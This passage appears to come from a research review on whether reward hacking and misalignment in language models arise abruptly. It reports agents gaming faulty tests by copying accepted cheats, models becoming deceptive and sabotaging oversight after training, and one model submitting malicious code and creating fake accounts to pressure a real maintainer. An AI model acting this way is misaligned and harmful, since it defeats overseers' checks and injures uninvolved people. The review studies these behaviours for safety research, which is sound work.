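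Results varied even between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five further runs, and the typical error was 24%. Their models and tasks are very different from Xu's, but chance variation this large makes a comparison between single runs hard to interpret.

Their own prediction tool, also called SimHack, had an error of 11%. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and updates them by a smooth rule learned from earlier runs. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the broad course of hacking and the time of its onset in runs of the larger one. A rapid rise in hacking therefore doesn't require the best action to change at that moment. The loophole was open from the first step, and the slow early growth of rare actions, calculated earlier, could explain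 the delay.

Deng and colleagues cite several other studies in which reinforcement learning quickly amplified a rare exploit, including work on Anthropic's production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). But many reports contain too few measurements to show whether the rise was sudden. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for instance, compares models before training, after they have learned from examples and after reinforcement learning. In tests on a different set of coding problems, reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate of Qwen3-8B from 3% to 17%. The increase could have come in one step or over the whole run.

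### Misalignment that spreads to other topics

Training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it malicious on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it by training o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance. The models became more misaligned as training went on. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

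Scoring answers against a threshold can make such a change look more sudden than it is. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its score passed a threshold. If that threshold were 70 and the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 5, a steady rise in the average score from 60 to 80 would increase the share of misaligned answers from 2% to 98%, with most of the increase in the middle. Later checkpoints also gave more incoherent answers, so Wang and colleagues used the last one at which incoherence was still low, which may have come before the end of the rise.

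A model can change internally before its answers visibly change. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Adding more of it made the model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. In some cases, the feature revealed misalignment before it showed up in sampled answers. Experimenters can also adjust the feature in small steps, which would be a good way to test how sharply behaviour responds to an internal change.

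Misalignment of this kind can be quick to undo. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, training on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely. These examples show the model what to write, so it doesn't have to find the better behaviour by chance. Developers who know which behaviour they want can therefore avoid the very long waiting times calculated for nearly deterministic policies, which apply to learning by trial and error.

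### One accepted cheat

Of these experiments, the one that came closest to a full flip in behaviour changed only the input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests, but agents could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which the software marked any that passed the visible tests as accepted. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record held only honest work and 94% when it held a cheating submission marked as accepted.

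In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. For GPT-4.1 it raised the log-odds of cheating by about 4.1, and the next two together added only about 0.9. This looks more like one dominant heuristic than several equal ones.

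A record either contains a cheat or doesn't, but Vaid weakened the cue in other ways and found intermediate rates of copying. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered it from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, where the record didn't label submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. The behaviour was thus sensitive to small pieces of text, but it wasn't all or nothing.

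An accepted cheat gives an agent both a working method and evidence that cheating gets accepted. Among agents working alone, seeing the code for a working cheat raised cheating only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests had a larger effect, even without an example. Of the lone agents who were told this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told. So the agents seem to have responded partly to what would be accepted, as premise 3 requires. That can't be the whole explanation, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

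These percentages don't show how random each agent's decision was. A model that cheats in 58% of cases might have a 58% chance of cheating on every problem, or it might always cheat on some problems and never on others. Most of Vaid's conditions gave each of the same 14 problems to six agents, so the records could help distinguish these possibilities. In the first case, all six agents would make the same choice on only about 4% of problems. If the model were nearly deterministic, all six would agree on most problems.

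Sharp responses in individual agents can add up to a gradual change in a group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the others. Yet on the first problem, the share of cheaters took three rounds to rise from 11% to 30%.

Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also says that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In a study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

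A model's own earlier cheating may also encourage it to cheat again, though the evidence is less clear. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the trick, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again. But some runs might have been more prone to cheating from the start. If half the runs cheated in 80% of games and the other half never did, the overall rate would be 40% and the rate after a first cheat would be 80%, even if cheating had no effect on later behaviour. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

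### Facts that did not stop an attack

In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later replayed the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, cut off the record just before the model submitted the code. To the model's summary of its work so far, they added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

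The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate did not change, and with all 16 the model attacked every time. But when asked directly, the model began to say more often than not, at about four clarifications, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A model can therefore change what it says about a situation without changing how it acts.

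The steps were small and evenly spaced, which makes this one of the better tests of the input axis. A flat result doesn't contradict the flip argument, because if harm to a stranger carries almost no weight in what the policy maximises, learning that the stranger is real won't bring the options closer in value. A habit of finishing tasks would also produce a flat result. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model accepts conclusions that let it complete the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments that he was simulated than any other model they tested, and none of the invalid arguments concluded that he was real.

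The model attacked in all 25 runs before the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and in only 3 of 25 afterwards. The first result means the true attack rate before the change was very likely above 88%. This is close to a behavioural flip, but an explicit prohibition is a much stronger intervention than another clarification. Weaker wording, such as a request to look for other routes first, might have produced intermediate rates.

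Repeated runs from one fixed point also show directly how random the decision was. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A two-way choice at 83% has an entropy of 0.46 nats, about two thirds that of a coin flip. Mythos 5's decision was therefore far from deterministic at that point in the task, but it was nearly certain at the point the Institute chose, with all the clarifications in place.

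Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

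GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles as their reason for not attacking, while the other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. A model held back only by obstacles has reason to attack once it can overcome them. This is the most direct support in these experiments for premise 1, that growing capability can move a harmful option past a crossing point.

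The rate fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1, the sharpest change between related models in the table, and towards safer behaviour. The cause is unclear, because the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret too, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. There are no models in between to test. Each figure is also an average over very different challenges, which hides how random the individual decisions were.

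### Which experiments bear on entropy

These experiments varied network size, rewards, training recipes, shared records and clarifications. None deliberately varied the policy's randomness while holding everything else fixed. The abrupt changes in behaviour are therefore compatible with the idea that nearly deterministic policies cause flips, but the experiments don't test it.

For models in use, *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* comes closer to testing whether near-determinism causes abrupt flips, because it compares temperatures without changing the weights or the reward. For training, the grid experiment by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest. They varied only the entropy bonus, but they measured where the agent ended up and did not measure how abruptly it switched.

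Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one language model with the same task rewards but different entropy targets, using a method like STARE. After checking that the copies were equally good at the tasks, they would give each one a choice between honest work and a forbidden shortcut, raising the shortcut's stated chance of success one percentage point at a time. If lost entropy causes abrupt flips, the copies with less entropy should switch to the shortcut over a narrower range of stated chances. If the abruptness comes from earlier training on worked examples, as Ge and colleagues suspect, the ranges should be about the same. Running each copy at several sampling temperatures would show how much of any difference a user could undo without retraining.
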